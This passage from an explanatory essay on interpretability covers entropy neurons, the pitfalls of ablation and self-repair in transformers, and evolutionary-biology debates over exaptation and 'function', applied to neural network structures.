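Dawes and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 350 million weights. It was present before training, grew stronger during training, and appeared in the attention scores of global layers that had no position codes. The window layers in most of these models had rotary codes, which favour nearby tokens, but the pattern also appeared without those codes. Kimi K3, a recent large model, also leaves position codes out of its global layers. A side effect of saving computation may now provide position information that designers used to supply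 with a dedicated component.

### Normalization and confidence

Designers put normalization into transformers to keep training stable. Normalization also shrinks the rest of a vector when one part is very large, as happens with massive activations. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that use this effect to make a model less certain of its predictions.

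After the last layer, a language model normalizes the residual stream vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 turns 768 channels into 50,257 scores. But about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any score. A few neurons in the last feed-forward block, known as entropy neurons, have large output weights that point almost entirely in these directions.

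A neuron that writes in a direction that affects no token's score can still make the model less confident, without changing which token is most likely, because normalization rescales the whole vector. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has a length of 10 and gives two candidate tokens scores of 4 and 0. The first token then has a probability of 98%. If a neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at right angles to that part, in a direction that affects no score, the total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. Normalization then halves the part that affects the scores, so the scores become 2 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 88%.

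To check that this happens in a real model, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalization factor at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the smallest GPT-2, but it made the effect of six entropy neurons much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion weights.

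The neurons slightly raise the loss when the model is right and prevent very large losses when it is confidently wrong. This matters, for example, in repeated text, where induction heads make the model very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they kept one entropy neuron's activity from rising above its average during the copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activity almost back to its level in the first passage, so the heads evidently help to activate it.

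This mechanism requires normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained a larger GPT-2 to work without normalization. Ablating the entropy neurons then no longer had any effect.

The neurons' large weights suggest that the neurons are useful, since weight decay would have shrunk the weights if the gradient had not maintained them. The origin of the nearly unread directions is less clear. The neurons might have taken over directions that were left over, or training might have cleared the directions because the neurons were already using them. Finding out would require tracking both the neurons and the directions through training.

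Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence without relying on this side effect, by acting directly on the scores. They move the scores towards or away from overall token frequencies, as channel 275 does in Dial's model.

### Rounding errors in a "linear" network

Gradient descent can use padding, masks and normalization because they are part of the formula it differentiates, which does not include rounding. A search method that only measures how well the whole system performs can also use effects outside that formula, as two older experiments show.

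A neural network normally alternates linear layers, which multiply and add, with nonlinear functions. Without the nonlinear functions, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. This holds in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 10⁻³⁸. TensorFlow, the software used in this experiment, replaced numbers of smaller magnitude with zero in most operations.

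OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, gives an example of the consequences. Add the numbers 2.5m, −1.6m and m, whose true sum is 1.9m:

- Starting with the first two gives 0.9m, which becomes 0. Adding m gives m.
- Starting with the last two gives −0.6m, which becomes 0. Adding 2.5m gives 2.5m.

Rounding makes even addition nonlinear near zero. Foerster built a network from only linear layers and scaled its internal values down into this range. Ordinary training could not exploit the rounding, because the software computes gradients as if the arithmetic were exact. Foerster therefore used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that improve the result.

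On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 92% for a linear network trained in the ordinary way. The two networks differed in training method as well as in the scale of their numbers. But a stack of exactly linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer however it is trained, so a gain this large almost certainly comes from the rounding.

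Foerster set up the scaling on purpose, so this showed that a system can use rounding errors, but training did not come across them unprompted.

### A chip that needed unconnected cells

An earlier experiment did produce such a surprise. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The chip consists of small logic cells, each connected to its four neighbours. The chip's designers intended the cells to output clean zeros and ones and to influence one another only through the wires.

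Thompson wanted a block of 10 × 10 cells to output 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or external timing parts, and each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, so the circuit had to distinguish signals that last tens of thousands of times longer than a single cell's reaction.

A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The program started with 50 random strings, tested every circuit on the real chip, and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson stopped the run after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

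To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as possible at a constant 0 or 1 without harming performance. Only 32 cells had to remain active, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though the cell's own output was unconnected. Two active connections between other cells did pass through this cell. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

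The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10 °C range of the experiment but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. On a different block of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score on that block, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

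The circuit clearly depends on the unconnected cells, but we do not know whether they gave it an ability it would otherwise have lacked. The other cells may simply have adapted to a disturbance that was present as they evolved, like the later layer that cancels the offset c in the toy network. To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to repeat the evolution on a chip whose cells can influence one another only through wires.

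### Useful circuits taken over for another use

In the cases so far, a system came to use a side effect that had previously done nothing for it, like the skull sutures in the bottom row of Gould and Vrba's table. Networks can also reuse a part that already lowers the loss in another way, which is closer to the case of feathers.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) describe a possible example. They studied how language models pick up a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from a few examples in the prompt. Two kinds of attention head seemed responsible: induction heads, which continue repeated text, and function-vector heads, which produce a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector, taken from prompts with good examples, to a prompt with scrambled ones often lets the model do the task anyway.

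Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and that behaviour faded as the new one grew. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

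Yin and Steinhardt studied induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 trained models, removing heads of one kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Earlier studies had probably credited induction heads with the effects of heads that act as both kinds.

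One explanation is that induction is an early step, which training replaces with something more effective in the same heads. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is now divided. The first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage, which counts against the second. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

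This kind of reuse differs from the use of a by-product in two ways. Training already maintains an induction head before the new use begins, so the head's persistence doesn't depend on luck or a guarantee from the architecture. The new use may also displace the old one, whereas zero padding keeps an image's size constant whether or not the network uses it to infer position.

A trained part can also acquire a new use without changing. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) calls this exaptation. Bektursun froze a layer of Gemma 4 31B, trained only on text, and trained small new components around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. One of the layer's attention heads attends strongly to earlier occurrences of the same word when it processes English. Switching off this head reduced the robot's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while switching off a comparison head reduced it to 46.7%.

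The head is thus like the black heron's wing, which works as a sunshade without modification. But when Bektursun repeated the test with five training runs, the difference between the two heads was smaller on average. Across the whole layer, heads that were better at matching words in English did not tend to matter more to the robot, so it is uncertain whether the robot's controller was using word matching.

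## What removing a structure can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about massive activations, attention sinks and the other structures described so far comes from ablation. Researchers disabled a structure, saw performance fall, and concluded that the network depended on it. But the size of the fall also depends on what replaces the structure, how later layers respond, and whether the other weights are retrained.

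### What goes in place of the missing part

An ablation has to replace a part's output with some other value, because later layers always receive some number. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways the replacement can do damage. It deletes the information about the current input that the original value carried. It can also disrupt later layers, either because it looks like the value for a different input or because nothing like it occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second kind spoofing and argue that only the damage from deletion measures how much the part contributes.

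Suppose a part outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half. In one network, a later layer subtracts 10, so the result is −1 or 1. In another, the later layer subtracts 10 and squares the result, which is then always 1, so the difference between 9 and 11 is irrelevant. The table gives the mean squared difference between the normal output and the output after ablation:

| What replaces the part's output | Network that uses the difference | Network that ignores it |
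|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9,801 |
| The mean, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The value from a random input | 2 | 0 |
| The best constant | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the part's output with zero does the most damage in the network that ignores the difference between 9 and 11. Replacing it with the mean, 10, is also misleading in that network, because the part never outputs 10. Only the best constant (10 in the first network, 9 or 11 in the second) isolates the effect of deletion in both networks.

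Li and Janson call this method optimal ablation. If M(X) is the network's normal output and M(X, a) is its output with the part held at a, the best constant is the value of a that minimizes

E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

where L measures the difference between the two outputs and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average. Drawing replacements at random only averages the damage over many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure.

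One test used the smallest GPT-2 on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, so the next word should be "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the least damaging constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its mean, and 17.7% as much as using its values from random inputs. Most of the damage from the three usual methods therefore came from the values they inserted (spoofing) rather than from the loss of the original output.

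Researchers can also take the replacement value from a matched input, here the same sentence with different names. This tests for one particular piece of information, but they have to construct suitable pairs by hand. This method ranked the parts in nearly the same order as the best constant did (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero).

Setting a part to zero can strengthen its signal. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The midpoint is 2, and the signal is how far the output is above or below it. True statements normally put the output 1 above the midpoint and false statements put it 1 below, but setting the neuron to zero puts it 2 below. This doubles the signal for a false statement, and doubles and reverses it for a true one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all ablations on one scale for this reason,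 with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the opposite signal. For a neuron in Gemma 2, the same ablation method gave different values on this scale depending on the prompt.

The interventions answer different questions:

| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Set the output to zero | Does the network still work if this part adds nothing? |
| Set it to its mean | Does the network need the output to vary? |
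| Use the value from a random input | Does the network need the value that belongs to this input? |
| Use the value from a matched input | Does the network need the information in which the two inputs differ? |
| Use the best constant | How well can the rest of the network do without information from this part? |
| Substitute a simpler part | Which properties of the original does the network use? |
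| Remove the part and retrain briefly | Can the network easily learn to do without it? |

The fixed key and value that restored OpenCLIP's accuracy are an example of a simpler part.

### Three histories behind the same drop

A large drop shows that the other weights suit a network that contains the part. They might suit it because the part is an adaptation, because they have co-opted an accident, or because they have adjusted to a leftover that never helped. In the toy networks below, the structure in question is p, a or c, and a cannot change during training:

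| | Adaptation | Co-opted accident | Entangled leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | x + 3 | x + 3 | x |
| What the network computes | x + p | x + wa | x + c + b |
| Values before training | p = 0 | a = 10, w = 0 | c = 6, b = 0 |
| Values after training | p = 3 | a = 10, w = 0.3 | c = 3, b = −3 |
| Squared error after removing p, a or c | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Error after also removing w or b | 9 | 9 | 0 |
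| Error after retraining without p, a or c | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The same, if the network has a spare bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives 9 in all three cases. Also removing the part that cancels the leftover distinguishes it from the other two. In a real network that part usually has other functions, so retraining is often more practical because it lets b return to zero.

The last row shows a weakness of retraining. All three networks recover if they have a spare bias. In the first two, the bias takes over a function the network still needs, while in the third there was never a function to replace. Recovery alone therefore doesn't identify a leftover, and researchers also have to check whether another part of the network has taken over the function.

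Neither method distinguishes the adaptation from the co-opted accident. The two finished networks produce the same output and respond the same way to every test in the table. They differ in their history, since only a existed before anything used it.

Biologists face the same difficulty when a knockout is lethal although the missing part never brought a benefit.

### Removing normalization from GPT-2

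Normalization is a useful test case because its original purpose is known. Designers added it to stabilize training, but it is less obvious whether a trained model still needs it.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried removing layer normalization from the smallest GPT-2. The normalization divides each token's vector by that vector's own standard deviation. Heimersheim instead divided by a constant, the average standard deviation over some sample texts. Making this change throughout the model broke GPT-2, and fine-tuning (further training) could not repair it. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

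Removing the normalization layers one at a time worked much better. The loss rose after a removal, sometimes to around 20, and then fell again as the other weights adjusted. The first token initially needed its own constant because its vector is much longer than the others, but Heimersheim eventually removed this exception too. The best run took 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens. Its final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

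Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion weights. These are the losses on held-out text of the kind used for fine-tuning:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with normalization | Fine-tuned without normalization | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
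| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Without the control, removing normalization would seem to improve every model, when the improvement comes from extra training on this kind of text. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap, which suggests that normalization makes a small contribution that the other weights cannot replace. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range after gradually removing every normalization layer except the last.

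A model can show only a small average increase in loss and still fail badly on some texts. On The Pile, a more varied collection of texts, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. A few sequences accounted for nearly all of the increase, apparently because the model was extremely confident in wrong tokens. The medium model without normalization was also overconfident, and the entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. This fits the finding that entropy neurons lose their effect without normalization, though Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes as well.

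The initial collapse is therefore a poor measure of how much normalization contributes to GPT-2's predictions, because most of it came from weights that had been trained only on normalized vectors. On ordinary text, the lasting loss is a few hundredths, and control over confidence probably accounts for part of it. But all of these models had normalization for nearly all of their training, so the experiments do not show whether they could have learned as well without it.

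Retraining also changes more than the part under study. In the original medium model, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the version without normalization it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Baroni and colleagues had added a penalty on uneven vector lengths, but they saw the same change without it. The retrained model has thus lost its high-norm token as well as its normalization. Its performance shows what GPT-2 can become after a modest change, but the original may have worked differently.

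With enough retraining, a network could relearn everything from nothing, so how much retraining counts as brief is a matter of judgment. For comparison, one could train a new network from random weights for the same number of steps. If the retrained network does much better than the new one, most of its ability must have survived the removal.

### When removal understates importance

Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because later layers sometimes make up for the missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-weight model in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output raises the score of the model's highest-scoring answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let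 later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs everything downstream.

When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than usual. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

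It is puzzling that a network can compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. One earlier suggested explanation was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training steps occasionally break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect.

At least some of the compensation has a simpler origin. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models while the models processed ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in all the model families they studied, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head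 sometimes improved the prediction.

Part of this self-repair comes from the final normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the token's vector, and normalization then enlarges what is left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S 2% larger than S′, the score changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, although they consider the figure only a rough guide. This part of the effect is a by-product of normalization, much like a spandrel, although they had initially assumed that the models were repairing themselves on purpose. They suspect that other cases of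 self-repair may be by-products too.

Ahmad and colleagues go further, arguing that the compensating parts do nothing new after an ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by only 0.3. The neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, although a drop of 0.3 instead of 1 looks like a repair of 0.7.

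To test this idea, they gradually weakened and reversed a signal in four models that were judging statements as true or false. A backup component should not respond until the signal gets weak, whereas a component that constantly counteracts the signal should respond in proportion from the start. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of its range. The final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, so its share seems to depend heavily on the task and the component.

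These results favour standing opposition over backup in this task, though Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components because their weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". Other tasks may involve real backups.

Such opposition seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

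A small drop in performance after a single ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Removing several parts together can reveal what single removals miss, as happened with the registers of a small DINOv2 network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives another example from the smallest GPT-2, which has eight known backup heads for the task with Mary and John. It first ranked the heads by the damage from removing each one alone. This ranking scored 0.60 at separating the backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

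*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads at once from the much larger GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 points of repair in the answer's score, 0.51 of which came from other parts contributing more.

### Saphra's case for training history

Saphra warns that removing a structure may hurt a network's performance even though the structure no longer does anything useful. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she imagines a useful structure that forms early in training. The network later learns a better method and stops relying on the structure, but by then other parts have become entangled with it and cancel the noise it produces. Removing the vestigial structure upsets this balance, and performance falls. The structure resembles the toy leftover c, except that it was once useful.

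She adds in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, that interventions put a network into states that did not occur in training. Networks can behave erratically in such states whether or not the altered part matters, an effect close to what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Ablation can also miss structures that mattered only during training. Saphra compares them to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings. The selective neurons in image classifiers may be an example, since later research found that networks need them only briefly, early in training.

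The egg in the first essay's title belongs to the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists took the markings for camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they help the bird recognize its own eggs, because cuckoo finches lay theirs in prinia nests. Some of the best evidence for this kind of explanation comes from watching change over time. When nesting birds spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose their intricate markings. Saphra wants similar evidence for neural networks, from saved copies of the weights, comparisons between separately trained models, and experiments that alter training.

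She does not claim that every question needs such evidence. A finished network is enough to show that a neuron responds to a certain property, for example, and observations of training may need experiments to confirm them. The entangled vestige is also only a possibility, and neither essay gives a demonstrated example in a network. GPT-2 collapses without normalization but needs little of it after adjusting. This comes fairly close to an entangled vestige, except that normalization never became obsolete during training.

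### Syntactic attention in BERT

Saphra and her collaborators applied this approach to the BERT heads that link grammatically related words. According to her argument, the damage from removing these heads could also come from entanglement.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, measured how well attention reflects grammar. For each type of grammatical link, they chose the head that best identified it and counted how often its strongest attention connected the right words. Across 25 fully trained models with different random seeds, this score had no clear correlation with the loss or with grammatical ability. This could mean that the specialization matters little, that the models differed too little for an effect to show, or that the specialization only needs to reach a certain level.

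The training history is more informative. In three new runs, the score rose sharply at around step 20,000, as the loss began a steep fall that lasted until about step 30,000. Soon after the score rose, the models began to improve on BLiMP, a test in which a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. This order is consistent with the ability depending on the heads and makes it unlikely that the ability produced them, though something else could have caused both.

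To rule that out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L₀ is BERT's usual loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ suppresses the specialization and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tasks for which each model received extra training.

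| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the specialization was suppressed, neither the sharp rise in the score nor the later jump in grammatical ability occurred. This is good evidence that BERT normally needs the specialization to learn some of its grammar. It evidently learns other grammar in different ways, since its BLiMP accuracy under suppression was still above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The penalty discourages strong attention between related words, which are often informative for other reasons, so some of the higher loss may come from blocked information rather than from missing grammar heads.

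Promotion made both the specialization and the grammatical ability appear earlier, which is hard to explain if their similar timing is a coincidence. But the final models were no better at grammar and much worse overall. In these models, grammatical ability began to rise before the specialization had levelled off. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the specialization only needs to pass a threshold, which would also explain why its exact degree did not matter across the 25 models.

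Briefly suppressing the grammar heads slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think the heads compete with another useful strategy, which appears at around step 6,000 if the heads are suppressed. Models did worst when the suppression ended while this other strategy was emerging. Ablating the heads in a finished model would not have revealed that they can hinder learning early in training.

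All this makes the grammar heads a good candidate for an adaptation.

Researchers can also combine ablation with training history. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two heads in one layer began to attend to the word that determines the meaning at about the same time as the ability appeared, around step 1,000. Ablating such heads in each saved copy of the models had no effect before the ability appeared. Afterwards, it reduced the ability but did not eliminate it, especially in larger models, where other heads did similar work. If a structure were a co-opted accident, one would expect to find it in early copies, where removing it does no harm.

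### An order of tests

It makes sense to begin with the cheap tests on a finished network and turn to training only for the questions that they leave open:

1. **Replace the part's output with its mean or the best constant.** If performance holds up, the network does not need the output to vary on these inputs, though it may still need the constant. A large drop shows dependence but not its cause.
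2. **If the drop is small, measure the part's direct effect and remove likely backups with it.** A large direct effect or a large joint drop means that the single ablation understated the part's importance.
3. **If the drop is large, try simpler substitutes.** When one restores performance, the network does not need the properties that the substitute lacks.
4. **Remove the part and retrain briefly, and give an intact copy the same training.** A lasting gap suggests that the part contributes something the rest cannot quickly replace. If the gap closes, either another part has taken over the job or there was no job to do, so researchers need to look for a successor.
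5. **Repeat the ablation on saved copies from training.** If the structure is present before its removal does any harm, the network came to depend on it later, through co-option or entanglement. If the structure and the dependence appear together, an adaptation is more likely.
6. **Prevent the structure from forming, in several runs with different seeds.** If the networks do as well and nothing takes over, the structure was probably a leftover. If another structure takes over, the role matters but this carrier does not. If they do worse, the structure helps either the finished network or the learning process, and blocking it only early or only late in training can help to show which.

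## When a co-opted accident counts as an adaptation

A channel can grow large by chance, and training can then keep it large for a hundred thousand steps. Whether it is by then still an accident or has become an adaptation depends partly on how training works and partly on how those terms are defined. Biologists have argued about the terms since Gould and Vrba proposed "exaptation", and philosophers have several rival accounts of what gives a part a function.

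### Whether biology needs the word

A video about evolution described penguin wings as an exaptation because wings evolved for flying and penguins use them to swim. In *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Mayer (2015) objected that the wings have changed a great deal since penguins' ancestors flew. Their bones have become solid, flat and sharp-edged, and each change is an ordinary adaptation for swimming. The flying wing was itself a modified front leg. Nearly every adaptation reshapes something older, so if that counts as exaptation, nearly every adaptation is an exaptation and the term distinguishes almost nothing. Mayer prefers "sequential adaptation". The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar objection in 1995.

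The objection works better for feathers than for skull sutures, which selection never shaped for an earlier use. Gould and Vrba mainly wanted a word for traits like the sutures, and they agreed that later refinements to a co-opted trait are adaptations. Mayer's example of the kea, a New Zealand parrot, shows how close the two sides are. Keas cut into live sheep with beaks that evolved for foraging. Mayer thinks this may only be flexible use of an available tool, and would call it a new adaptation only if the beak or an inborn habit evolved to suit the new use. Gould and Vrba said much the same about the black heron's wing.

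Larson, Stephens and colleagues raise a more practical problem in *Exapting Exaptation*. Most traits are under several selection pressures that shift gradually, so there is often no moment at which a trait becomes exapted. They would reserve the word for deliberate changes of use, such as heating food with the microwaves that engineers first used for radar. Under that rule, gradient descent never exapts anything, because it follows the local slope of the loss without any goal. But an engineer who leaves out position codes because the causal mask already reveals word order would be exapting the mask.

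Biologists and psychologists have also disagreed about how much evidence a claim of exaptation needs. Gould suggested that language, art and much else in human life are by-products of a large brain. In 1998 the psychologist David Buss and colleagues answered that a claim of exaptation must specify where the trait came from, what it does now and how it acquired that use. In 2002 Paul Andrews and colleagues argued that researchers should call a trait an exaptation only after testing and rejecting the hypotheses that it is an adaptation.

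The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd replied in a 2017 paper written with Gould, who had died in 2002. They argued that some critics had seized on a passage in which Gould misspoke, and had redefined exaptation as a kind of adaptation with a designed function. They also rejected the standard of evidence, which they thought came from a worldview in which people expect adaptations everywhere.

They have a point about the standard, since one can always think of another adaptive hypothesis to reject. But it is reasonable to ask for a specific history, whichever explanation one favours. That history is much easier to trace in a network than in a human brain. In Dial's language model, for example, the extreme starting value for "the" was there before any output weight had learned to use it.

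### What "function" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "function". *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* distinguishes what a trait does from why it is there. It quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote that calling pumping the function of the heart means both that hearts pump and that they evolved because they pumped.

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins defended a version of the weaker meaning. On this *contribution account*, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system, regardless of the part's history. Researchers choose which system to consider, so the sound of a heartbeat has a function in a doctor's diagnosis, even though nobody thinks hearts evolved to make that sound.

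Ruth Millikan in 1984 and Karen Neander in 1991 defended the stronger meaning. On their *selection account*, a part's function is the effect that selection favoured it for in the past. This explains how a part can malfunction, because a heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a part's function should depend only on recent selection. On this *maintenance account*, the function is the effect that explains why selection has recently kept the part. Flight is therefore a function of a modern bird's feathers, regardless of how feathers originated.

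The accounts agree about the heart but not about traits with a less direct history:

| Effect | Contributes now | Selection built the trait for it | Selection has recently kept the trait for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart pumps blood | yes | yes | yes |
| The heart thumps | only to diagnosis | no | no |
| Skull sutures ease birth | yes | no | unclear |
| An enzyme steadies a damaged intron in bread mould | yes | no | yes |

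*Proper Function and Recent Selection* raises an objection that makes the entry for sutures unclear. Selection can maintain a trait only when there are alternatives to it. If no mammal has lately been born without sutures, selection has had nothing to remove, and the sutures persist only because skulls grow that way. A trait may also persist because selection favours one of its other effects. The paper proposes using continuing usefulness as the criterion instead of recent selection.

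### The dispute over functional DNA

In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported that 80.4% of human DNA is functional. Several journals and news reports announced the end of "junk DNA", the idea that most of the genome does nothing for the organism. ENCODE had counted DNA as functional if it showed certain biochemical activity, for instance if the cell copied it into RNA or it appeared to have a binding site for a regulatory protein.

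Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, reply that the junk hypothesis is that selection on organisms does not explain most of our DNA, whether or not that DNA is active. Some lungfish and salamanders have up to 36 times as much DNA as humans, while a pufferfish has an eighth as much as humans but about the same number of protein-coding genes. They cite estimates that the sequence of perhaps 90% of human DNA contributes nothing to fitness. ENCODE had used evidence about what DNA does to try to refute a claim about why it is there. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares this to saying that a car's hood has the function of harming pedestrians because it does so in a collision.

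ENCODE's standard was loose even for the contribution account, under which a function must contribute to some ability of a larger system. *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues, 2014) proposes keeping "function" for effects that selection favoured and calling the rest effects or roles. Gould and Vrba also used "function" and "effect" this way.

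Doolittle and Brunet ask three questions about a piece of DNA, and each has a counterpart for a channel in a network:

| Question about DNA | Question about a channel |
|---|---|
| Does it have any detectable effect on the organism? | Does it change what later layers compute? |
| Does that effect now help the organism survive and reproduce? | Does removing the channel raise the loss? |
| Does past selection for that benefit explain why the DNA is there? | Did the channel become large because this lowered the loss? |

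ENCODE addressed only the top row, and ablation addresses the middle row only approximately. *Estimating the prevalence of functional exonic splice regulatory information* describes a similar gap in genetics. Experimenters can find the places in a gene that contribute to the splicing of its RNA by mutating many places and seeing which mutations disrupt it. This doesn't identify the places where the disruption lowers fitness enough for selection to act on it.

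If the answers are yes, yes and no, the DNA may be an exaptation or a product of constructive neutral evolution. Doolittle and Brunet illustrate the latter with a gene that makes a poison and another that makes its antidote. If the antidote's activity came first, the poison could evolve without harming anything. Deleting the antidote gene now harms the organism, though deleting both genes does not. Selection keeps the antidote but never favoured its appearance. Doolittle and Brunet consider the status of such traits ambiguous, and say that the philosophers who distinguished the two meanings of function have not addressed them.

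### Applying the accounts to a massive activation

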